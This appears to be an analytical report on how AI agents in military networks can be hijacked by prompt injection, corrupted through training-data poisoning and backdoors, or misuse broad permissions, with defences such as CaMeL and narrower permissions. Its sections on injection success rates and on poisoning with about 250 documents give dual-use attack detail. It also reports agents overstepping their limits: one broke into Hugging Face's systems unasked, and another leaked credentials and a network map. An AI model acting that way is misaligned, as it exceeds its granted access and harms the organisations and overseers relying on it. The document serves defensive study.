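Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested a kind of agent closer to what a military cyber team would use. The agents, from an open-source tool called CAI, probe other computers for security flaws. They set up servers whose replies contained instructions, let CAI examine them, and tried 14 attacks ten times each. The servers hijacked the agent in 128 of the 140 attempts, taking about 20 seconds on average. Labeling the servers' replies as data did not prevent this. After the researchers added several layers of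 protection, none of 140 attempts succeeded.

Neither result is strong evidence about other tools, because the test covered only CAI. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI. The researchers tested the protections against the same attacks they had built them to stop, so a perfect score was to be expected. Still, the experiment shows that a defender's agent can be vulnerable to attack from the machine it is inspecting, and military cyber teams spend much of their time inspecting machines that an enemy may control.

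Newer models resist these attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes the model's safety tests, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarises the main results. On a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Attacks on agents that browse the web failed in all 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent. Anthropic later reported that another model, Mythos 5.1, was its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

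OpenAI published its own results on 7 October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, so about one indirect attempt in 35 got through. Because the two companies' figures come from different tests, they don't show whose model is safer. But OpenAI's results, like those of the 2025 competition, suggest that malicious instructions in outside text are harder to resist than those from a hostile user.

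A model can also score well on one benchmark while getting worse on another. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both statements can be true if they refer to different tests. A military buyer therefore needs to ask for the score on a test that resembles the planned use.

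Such tests are starting to appear for commercial products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest that offers prizes for indirect injections against agents as companies deploy them, including the surrounding software. Beam's developer, Reflection, co-sponsors the contest and is also one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks. A public contest like this would be difficult to run on those networks.

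### A hundred attempts

A low success rate offers less protection when attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. It passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt. A rate of 1 per cent is realistic, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives that figure for an attacker who combined several known techniques against Anthropic's browser extension. Reducing the rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10 per cent, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a chance of about 63 per cent.

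Real attempts are not independent, though, and this can considerably lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a model is immune in half of all situations and fails 2 per cent of the time in the rest. The average rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a random situation is only 43 per cent, and more attempts can never raise it above 50. An earlier Gray Swan test shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38 per cent of the time with ten and 99 per cent with 100.

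However, an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with some jumps that may have occurred when participants discovered a technique and reused it. But participants could see how the agent had responded, and an enemy who plants text in an intercepted message usually can't.

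Failures are also not independent when many agents run the same model. Suppose 100 headquarters each have an agent that summarises the same report, which contains an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success. If the agents fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, and usually only one or two do. If they all respond identically, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail and otherwise none do. On average one agent fails in both cases, but losing all 100 summaries at once is much more serious for an army than losing one occasionally.

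Real agents fall between these extremes. The same model can respond differently to the same text, and many attacks in the competition failed when the organisers repeated them. But some attacks worked on many models. The organisers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Buying models from several suppliers therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

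### Training, filters and safer designs

Developers' main defence is to train models to ignore instructions embedded in the material they process. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models, so that OpenAI could fix them before wider release. This kind of training probably explains much of the recent improvement. But OpenAI also says that its latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer distinguish between good and better models. The fall in measured rates may therefore overstate how much models have improved against new kinds of attack.

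Militaries will also have to install the newer models to benefit from better training. In the competition, models that anyone can download and run were generally easier to attack than Claude or GPT models. Such models suit isolated networks because a military can run them on its own servers, as NATO can with the Mistral and Meta models in its version of Maven. Dziemian and colleagues did not test a Mistral model, and the one Meta model they tested may differ from NATO's. Still, if a command takes a year to approve an update, attackers will have that time to study the weaknesses of the model it is using.

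Filters are a second line of defence. They scan incoming text for signs of an attack, or mark it as untrusted so that the model is less likely to obey it. Microsoft does both, according to PYMNTS. David C thinks marking helps but warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Military text is harder to filter because a captured order consists of instructions. A filter that blocked everything phrased as a command would block the documents analysts most want to read.

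Defences also tend to perform better in their developers' tests than against attackers who study them first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against human attackers and automated attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. This is a good reason to be cautious about the zero reported for CAI's guardrails.

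The most promising approach is to accept that the model may be fooled and to limit the harm that can result. David C favours safeguards in ordinary software, which applies a fixed rule regardless of what the model has read. He recommends a principle from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an agent that handles emails from strangers should not have any tool that its owner would not give to a stranger.

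In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published CaMeL, one of the first major designs along these lines. CaMeL splits the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A reading model handles the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only supply values for the program, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before taking any action. An injected instruction can still corrupt a value but can't add a step to the plan.

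This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks such as managing email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That loss is modest for office work, but it would probably be larger in intelligence work, where what an analyst does next often depends on what the last document said. A plan written before anyone has opened a captured notebook can't include following up a name found in it.

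David C's principle would be even more restrictive in a headquarters. An agent reading an intercepted message would have no privileges, because the enemy who wrote it has none. It could translate or summarise the message for an analyst, but it could not update a target list or send a tasking order to a drone. Commanders who want agents to turn information into action quickly will be tempted to make exceptions.

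Even a strict design doesn't stop false information. If a message says that a bridge is intact when it isn't, the reading model will pass on the error without any injection, and an injected instruction could make it misreport an accurate message. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that software outside the model should authorise every action, with human confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification for high-risk ones. They argue for this approach rather than testing it, but independent verification does address a weakness of human approval, since a person who checks a proposed action against the agent's own summary is still relying on the agent.

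### Do isolated networks make the problem easier?

Isolation removes several advantages that attackers had in the competitions. An enemy outside an isolated network can't see the conversation, may not know which tools the agent has and usually never learns whether an attempt worked. Getting stolen data out is also much harder. Blind attempts against a well-isolated system would therefore probably succeed less often than the measured rates suggest.

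Some military tools add limits within the network. Marine Corps Times reports that the Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, which lets users restrict which Army data a model can reach and keeps that data separate from prompts and outside sources. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit who co-founded a security company, compared a model hijacked by injected text in such a system to a spy who can't leave one room. Caspi thinks organisations can't fully prevent injection and should focus on limiting its effects.

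Isolating a network doesn't keep out the enemy's words if the network's purpose is to analyse them. Staff deliberately carry intercepts and captured documents across the air gap. They can check that a file contains no malicious program and bears the right classification, but these checks aren't designed to detect a sentence that might redirect a model. A human reader may not see the sentence either, since Marine Corps Times notes that attackers sometimes use white or tiny text. Converting documents to plain text before anyone reads them would make hidden text visible, but readers could still miss an instruction that looks like an ordinary part of the document.

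Stealing a file requires a route out of the network, but hiding a report from a commander or moving a target down a list doesn't. The attacker would only have to wait for the effect on the battlefield. An enemy could also practise on publicly available models, although the competition suggests this has limits. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25 to 64 per cent of the time on weaker models.

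Vetting works best where the military controls who writes the inputs. An assistant that reads only maintenance manuals and the unit's own supply records gives an enemy few openings, and isolating the assistant reduces them further. An agent that reads intercepts is more exposed than most office assistants, because some of its inputs come from a hostile state with the money and motive to spend months planning an attack.

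### Known cases

No prompt injection attack on a fielded command system appears to be publicly known. The officers and former officers interviewed by Marine Corps Times warned that such attacks were coming and gave examples involving commercial products. In one demonstration, OpenAI's Atlas browser was asked to analyze a document about horses that contained hidden commands, and it replied "Trust No AI". Researchers have also found more serious flaws in Microsoft's Copilot. Cross describes one, known as EchoLeak, that could have let an attacker extract a company's data without a user clicking anything.

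The lack of known military cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A military that discovered one would probably keep it secret, and a well-made injection produces an answer that looks normal. Finding one afterwards would require a record of everything the model had read and done, which the Army's early NGC2 prototype did not keep. But there may have been none, since GenAI.mil is only a year old and an enemy trying to get into an American network may still find an unpatched server easier to attack than a language model.

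## Can corrupted data change what a military model reports?

Yes, an attacker can change a model's behaviour by corrupting the data it learns from or consults, without giving it an instruction. This is called data poisoning. Researchers have poisoned models in laboratories, but no confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military's model appears to be public. Fooling a military's sensors with decoys and camouflage is much older, and real cases are easy to find.

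Crude poisoning makes a model worse at its job, which ordinary tests would probably reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, gives the hypothetical example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. After poisoning, it treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the model misbehaving.

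### Public text

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of adding to that text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of it to corrupt the model, which would make large models very hard to poison.

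*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to implant a harmless backdoor, which would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

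For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. One earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the text, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not make the poisoned documents less effective.

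The study does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt the models the Pentagon uses, which are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. Developers also train their models to be helpful and safe after pre-training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, earlier research had also found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safeguards than to make them produce gibberish. An enemy would want something even subtler, such as a model that leaves one unit out of its summaries, and the study gives no figure for how many documents that would take.

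A developer can search its training text for poisoned pages and test the finished model. A military that buys the model usually can't see the text, so it has to rely on the developer's checks and its own tests. Those tests are unlikely to include the trigger unless someone already suspects what it is.

### Fine-tuning on military data

A military or its supplier may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection such as old intelligence reports or labelled drone images. Far fewer people can reach this data. They include the staff who choose it, the contractors who collect and label it, and any intruder on the network that stores it.

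The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The Llama model otherwise performed about as well as one without the backdoor, so an acceptance test of its general abilities would not have exposed the backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that an enemy might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that there is less research on how practical this would be.

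Image recognition may be harder to poison. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, assembled a small set of pictures of military and civilian vehicles and poisoned an object detector, software that finds and labels objects in an image. They report in *AutoDetect* that the attack worked only after they had poisoned a substantial portion of the data, and they doubt that an enemy could easily do the same. Their dataset was too small to settle the question, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the figure of 250 applies to every kind of model.

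Adding clean data does not always help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

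Clarke and colleagues think the clean data works by providing a contrast. In their view, the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German goes with Michael or with number lists in general, and the ordinary lists show that it goes with Michael. If the effect also occurs in larger models, a contractor's data could pass inspection and then create a backdoor once the military mixed it with clean data of its own. The experiments covered only two small language models and a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference. Even so, it would be sensible to test the model trained on the full mixture as well as each supplier's batch.

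### The documents a model consults

Many military assistants, including those on GenAI.mil, look up information before they answer. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. A corrupted document in such a store can change the model's answers immediately, without any training, even if the document contains only a wrong number and no hidden instruction.

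*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes this threat for AI systems that carry out scientific research. An attacker with no access to the system uploads an altered copy of a public dataset. When an honest scientist asks a question, the system finds the altered copy, and its analysis wrongly supports or undermines a hypothesis. The scientist's honesty makes the false conclusion more credible. An intelligence analyst could be misled in the same way about how much fuel a port had received if the model used shipping data from a broker whose own source had been corrupted.

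Anyone can try to plant false information on the open web for a model to retrieve. An attacker targeting an internal document store would need permission to edit it, control of an ally's or supplier's data feed, or a way into the network. Corrupted documents are easier to repair than a poisoned model, because staff can restore the correct version and ask the question again. But they first have to discover the error and find out which answers relied on it, and by then some of those answers may be part of a plan.

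Wrong reference data contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. No AI or enemy action was involved. The US government said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that none of the databases it used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. China did not accept the explanation.

### Decoys, tyres and stickers

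Poisoning changes a model or its reference material, and can affect everyone who uses them until someone repairs the damage. An enemy can also deceive a sensor by changing the scene in front of it, which causes the model to misreport that scene but leaves the model and its reference material unchanged. This requires some control over what the sensor will record, but no access to a network or a dataset.

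Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The model they tested misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle. They designed the stickers using detailed knowledge of the model, which an enemy would often lack.

Real military cases provide less precise evidence of what the software did. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had apparently mistaken the replicas for real launchers, so the case tells us more about people than about AI. Russia has covered parked bombers with car tyres. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's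 wings made it hard for many image-recognition models to recognise it as a plane. It is not publicly known whether the tyres have ever saved a bomber.

An enemy could also combine the two approaches by poisoning a detector's training data and later displaying the trigger in the field. Liezenga and colleagues studied visible patches because an enemy can put one on a tank without access to the military camera observing it. They consider it unrealistic that an enemy could tamper with the images inside such a well-protected camera.

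Some models have similar weaknesses even though nobody has poisoned their training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, calls these "natural" Trojans, "Trojan" being IARPA's word for a backdoor in a model. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and an enemy who discovered this could exploit it like a planted trigger. A military would therefore have to look for these weaknesses even if it could guarantee that its training data had not been poisoned.

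Analysts usually detect a decoy by checking it with another kind of sensor. A wooden launcher that looks real in a photograph can look wrong on radar or in infrared, although better decoys imitate radar and infrared signatures too. A person who sees the original image may also notice something odd, but the commander may never see that image.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The Pentagon controls few of these stages. Toh and Mullins write that it mostly rents its commercial AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models, algorithms and data pipelines behind operational decisions. Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development.

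Removing a supplier's model from military systems can take a long time. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 in a dispute over contract terms, but Toh and Mullins cite media reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. If investigators found a backdoor in a widely used model, the military would face the same technical difficulty with much less time.

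A vendor update can replace a model the military has tested with one trained on data the military has never seen. Earlier test results may no longer apply, and a backdoor in the new version could reach many commands at once. But refusing updates would mean going without improvements, including better resistance to prompt injection.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has made the most detailed case against using commercial models in military targeting and intelligence. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) base their argument on traceability. Builders of military and safety-critical systems normally document everything that goes into a product to rule out tampering. But commercial models learn from vast amounts of web data, and from examples and ratings by workers whom the military can't identify, any of whom might introduce a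 backdoor. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that the military may need to insulate its AI from commercial models altogether. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". A follow-up, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argues that these models should meet the same assurance standards as other defence systems.

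Militaries also have good reasons to buy commercial models. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, but accept that commercial technology can save money, make use of private innovation and free resources for core defence work. Liezenga and colleagues, who work on military image recognition, write that developing such systems without pretrained models or open datasets is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data.

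The traceability argument is convincing about what a buyer can't check, but it doesn't show that a military could do better by training its own model. The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study needed 260 billion tokens of text. A military training a competitive model would almost certainly have to use public text too, with the same risk of poisoning and probably less experience in filtering it. The argument is strongest for models that help choose targets, where a wrong answer can kill people and a smaller model with a documented dataset may be good enough, and much weaker for an assistant that drafts travel forms.

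### Ways to find corrupted data

One defence is data provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. This is practical for fine-tuning data and internal documents because the military decides what to include. It is much harder for pre-training data. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models that go into modern AI. Provenance also can't establish that an item is true. A fully documented video from a trusted drone may still show a decoy, such as a wooden rocket launcher.

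Another approach is to examine the finished model for backdoors. IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of doing this, and research teams competed to identify backdoored models in a series of tests. They settled on two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, but in large ones the signs of a backdoor are too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably the most successful in the competition.

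Some of the best detection results depended on the backdoors having reliable triggers. In one round with language models, where every trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the leading detectors from four teams achieved perfect scores. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers had made only a small difference. An enemy with many chances to use a trigger might accept an unreliable one, so a clean result from a detector is only moderately reassuring.

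TrojAI did not find a reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. Its detectors also raised false alarms, partly because of natural Trojans. The programme did not evaluate AI agents, advanced reasoning models or the largest language models, the kinds the Pentagon is now adopting. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem and recommend that organisations set up their own AI red teams. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is doing this for battlefield systems.

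Weight analysis also requires access to the model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Google generally keep secret. A military can scan an open model that it runs on its own servers. But open models generally did worse in the prompt injection competition, so it may have to choose between a model it can inspect and one that is harder to trick.

Liezenga and colleagues developed a detector for poisoned images that doesn't need access to the model. It learns to compress and rebuild normal images, then flags images with sections it rebuilds badly. It outperformed the existing methods they compared it with, but they tested it on only one type of visible patch and a small collection of vehicles.

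The remaining defence is to compare the model's answer with an independent source. This can expose a false report whether it came from a backdoor, a corrupt document or a decoy, but it is hard to ensure that the sources are independent. In the Belgrade case, planners checked the target against other databases, but those also had the embassy in the wrong place. Platforms such as Maven make comparison easier by gathering many sources on one screen, but two entries may come from the same broker or sensor.

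### Can an enemy predict which data will matter?

A sceptic might object that poisoning a military model through public text requires too much foresight. An attacker would have to publish pages that a developer collects and does not filter out. The backdoor would have to survive the rest of training, and the military would have to buy that model and use it for a decision worth corrupting. All this could take years. Anthropic makes part of this argument when it says that knowing how many pages are needed helps attackers little, because their main difficulty was always getting those pages into the training data. It adds that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it.

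This is a good reason to consider pre-training the least promising stage for an attack on one particular military, but not to ignore it. The Pentagon has published the names of its main suppliers, and Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that adversaries can study the public models on which its systems are based. With a backdoor, the attacker also doesn't have to predict what an analyst will ask and can present the trigger when it becomes useful. A state could also plant many backdoors in the hope that one survives.

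The objection is much weaker for documents and sensors. An enemy knows that analysts will be looking for its tanks and ships, and it decides where to put the real ones and the decoys. A contractor or an insider may know which documents the military will use for fine-tuning. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) expect data corruption to become a military strategy as AI analysis spreads, and they note that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision systems too. Each therefore has a reason to learn how to corrupt other countries' data and to worry about its own.

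The gaps in public records would make it hard to tell whether anyone has begun corrupting the data military models use. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed the places where organisations could share warning signs of tampered models and datasets, as they already do for malicious software. One of the main public databases of AI vulnerabilities listed just 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports of specific cases, and many attacks go unreported.

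## What does an AI agent with military accounts and permissions put at risk?

An AI agent puts at risk whatever its account can read, change or run. If an enemy hides an instruction in a report and an agent that can only edit a unit's supply records obeys it, the likely harm is a wrong supply figure. If an agent that manages user accounts obeys a similar instruction, it could create a login for the enemy. A 1 per cent failure rate might be acceptable for the supply agent but far too high for the account agent.

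An agent with permission to read secrets can leak them if it also has a way to send them out, such as a web connection. Permission to change data lets a misled agent corrupt records that other people rely on, even on a network with no outside connection. Permission to run programs is usually the most dangerous, because a program can often both read and change data.

The Pentagon's official use of AI has sometimes been fairly cautious. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes its use of Claude as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude was used only in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to "effectors", the military's term for weapons and other equipment that acts on the world. But Kahn's description doesn't cover the Army's newer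 network agents or tools that staff connect without permission.

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody has misled it. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent pursuing its assigned goal broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI had not told it to attack the company. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, thinks a similar federal incident could occur if an agent doing authorised security testing strayed into a neighbouring system. Written instructions are therefore a weak limit on an agent unless the network also enforces them.

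### Acting under a person's account

Networks mostly allow or refuse a request based on who sent it. American military staff typically log in with a smart card and a PIN, which are good evidence that the right person is at the keyboard. The software then treats every request in that session as coming from that person. If the person lets an agent use the session, or gives it a password or an access key, the agent's requests carry that person's name and pass the same checks.

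An agent running on an administrator's own laptop may pass zero-trust checks, which usually test whether an account is allowed to take a given action from that device at that time. Monitoring software could still flag the account for entering 50 commands a minute at three in the morning, if someone has set it up to look for that.

Some checks on people also happen away from the computer. An administrator has passed a background investigation, has had security training and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Most administrators would wonder why a web page was asking for their password. None of this vetting covers an agent that uses an administrator's account. The activity logs also record the agent's actions under the administrator's name, so an investigator may not be able to tell who did what.

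### The pull towards broad access

Agents, too, are more useful when they can draw on pooled data. A planner who asks whether a brigade can move on Thursday needs to know about fuel, vehicle repairs, roads and the number of soldiers on leave. If those records sit in four separate systems, an agent with access to one can give only part of the answer. An agent with access to all four might answer in a minute, but anyone who hijacks it can also reach all four. The agent then provides a path between parts of the network that may still be officially separate.

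Pooling information can also make facts secret that were not secret separately. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, gives an example in 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese account of an investigation by the American magazine WIRED. The location of some hazardous material and the weak points of the building that stores it may each be unclassified, but together they could help someone plan an attack. American classification rules therefore allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

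That rule is much harder to apply to a large pool of documents than to a single report. A collection of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs, before counting combinations of three or more. Officials can check 1,000 documents one at a time, but not half a million pairs. Most pairs are harmless, and an analyst working by hand would probably never put the dangerous ones together. An agent that searches the whole collection for anything relevant to a question could combine them by accident.

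Users themselves add to the information an agent could expose. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* cites research showing that people often disclose more to a conversational AI than to another person or a questionnaire, especially if it feels anonymous and non-judgemental. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure how soldiers behave. But if staff give the same assistant files and questions every day, its saved history becomes a collection that no official chose to assemble. An agent with access to that history could also pass a secret to a colleague with the right clearance but no need to know it.

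### The Accenture case

On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that an AI agent had run on a Pentagon network for two months through a contractor's personal account. Her report relies on unnamed sources, and Accenture, the consulting company that employs the contractor, disputes the allegations. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report for The Next Web, which had not verified it independently.

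According to WIRED's sources, the contractor connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet but is heavily secured. The contractor gave the agent their login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The credentials gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent also saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf.

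The agent had to use the internet for some of this work, and in doing so it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, to avoid adding to the danger. NIST had already flagged the site as high risk because a flaw there could let attackers slip instructions to an AI coding agent and steal credentials. Neither account of the WIRED report mentions any sign that someone exploited the flaw in this case. If the sources are right, the agent may have leaked the credentials just by using an unsafe tool to do its job.

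A source told WIRED that the incident was "100 percent a national security threat". Federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The sources said that Accenture did not at first report this one to the government and that its staff did not at first consider it serious or urgent. Accenture replied that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", without saying by whom, and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

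Accenture's statement doesn't make clear which allegations it considers false. It could mean that the agent never ran on the network, that it ran but sent nothing sensitive, or that the incident did not have to be reported. It is also unknown whether the outside site kept the credentials or whether anyone else obtained them. There is no evidence that hackers used them to enter a secret or top secret network.

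Isolation would not necessarily protect those networks from the consequences. 凤凰网 reports that developers test some tools and code on NIPRNet before installing them on isolated networks. Someone with the leaked credentials could in principle hide a backdoor in that code and wait for staff to carry it across. Williams said that the government's automated code checks look for accidental flaws and might not detect a deliberate backdoor, and that AI produces code much faster than people can review it. Experts described this route as possible, but nobody has reported that it happened.

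The case also suggests that banning a tool isn't enough to keep it out. Defense Department staff were not allowed to use Claude at the time, and Anthropic pointed WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation. But the contractor apparently had an agent that could do hours of tedious work and a password that would let it start. The founder of Hunter Strategy, a Washington IT consultancy, said the government presses contractors to deliver faster and more cheaply, and a company that admits to an incident risks losing its contracts. Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million from the Defense Department.

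### The Binance theft

On the day WIRED published its report, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies responsibility. Binance's systems are civilian, but they had to withstand the same kind of adversary that military systems face.

According to Binance, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, the attack began in June, when a developer on its digital wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September another engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attacker used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet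 developers' computers. Nine days later, the attacker used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to begin withdrawing money, taking the first 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments from a wallet. The attacker had instead reached a service that could submit withdrawals and used it to submit them. As in the attack on Viasat's modems, the attacker misused a system that already had the necessary authority.

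He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, later said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that she thought the theft might be linked to overly broad access for internal AI tools, but the final technical cause was still unknown. It isn't clear from these accounts what the tool could do or how the attacker used it, so we can't say how much harder the theft would have been without it.

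Binance admitted that permissions had grown too broad, even though it had used a zero-trust design since a breach in 2019 and had billions of dollars to lose. Zero trust offers little protection when the permissions on record are too generous, and the same problem could arise in a headquarters where commanders want faster answers.

### Separate identities and narrower permissions

One remedy is to give each agent an account of its own. Administrators could then limit what the agent may do, see its actions in the logs and switch it off without locking out the person it works for. When an agent acts for someone, the safest rule is to allow only what both of them may do:

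allowed actions = (the person's permissions) ∩ (the agent's permissions)

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two sets. A junior clerk could not use a powerful agent to read a general's files, and a general's AI travel assistant could not reach war plans just because the general can. David C's recommended principle would add a third set, the permissions of whoever wrote the text the agent is reading.

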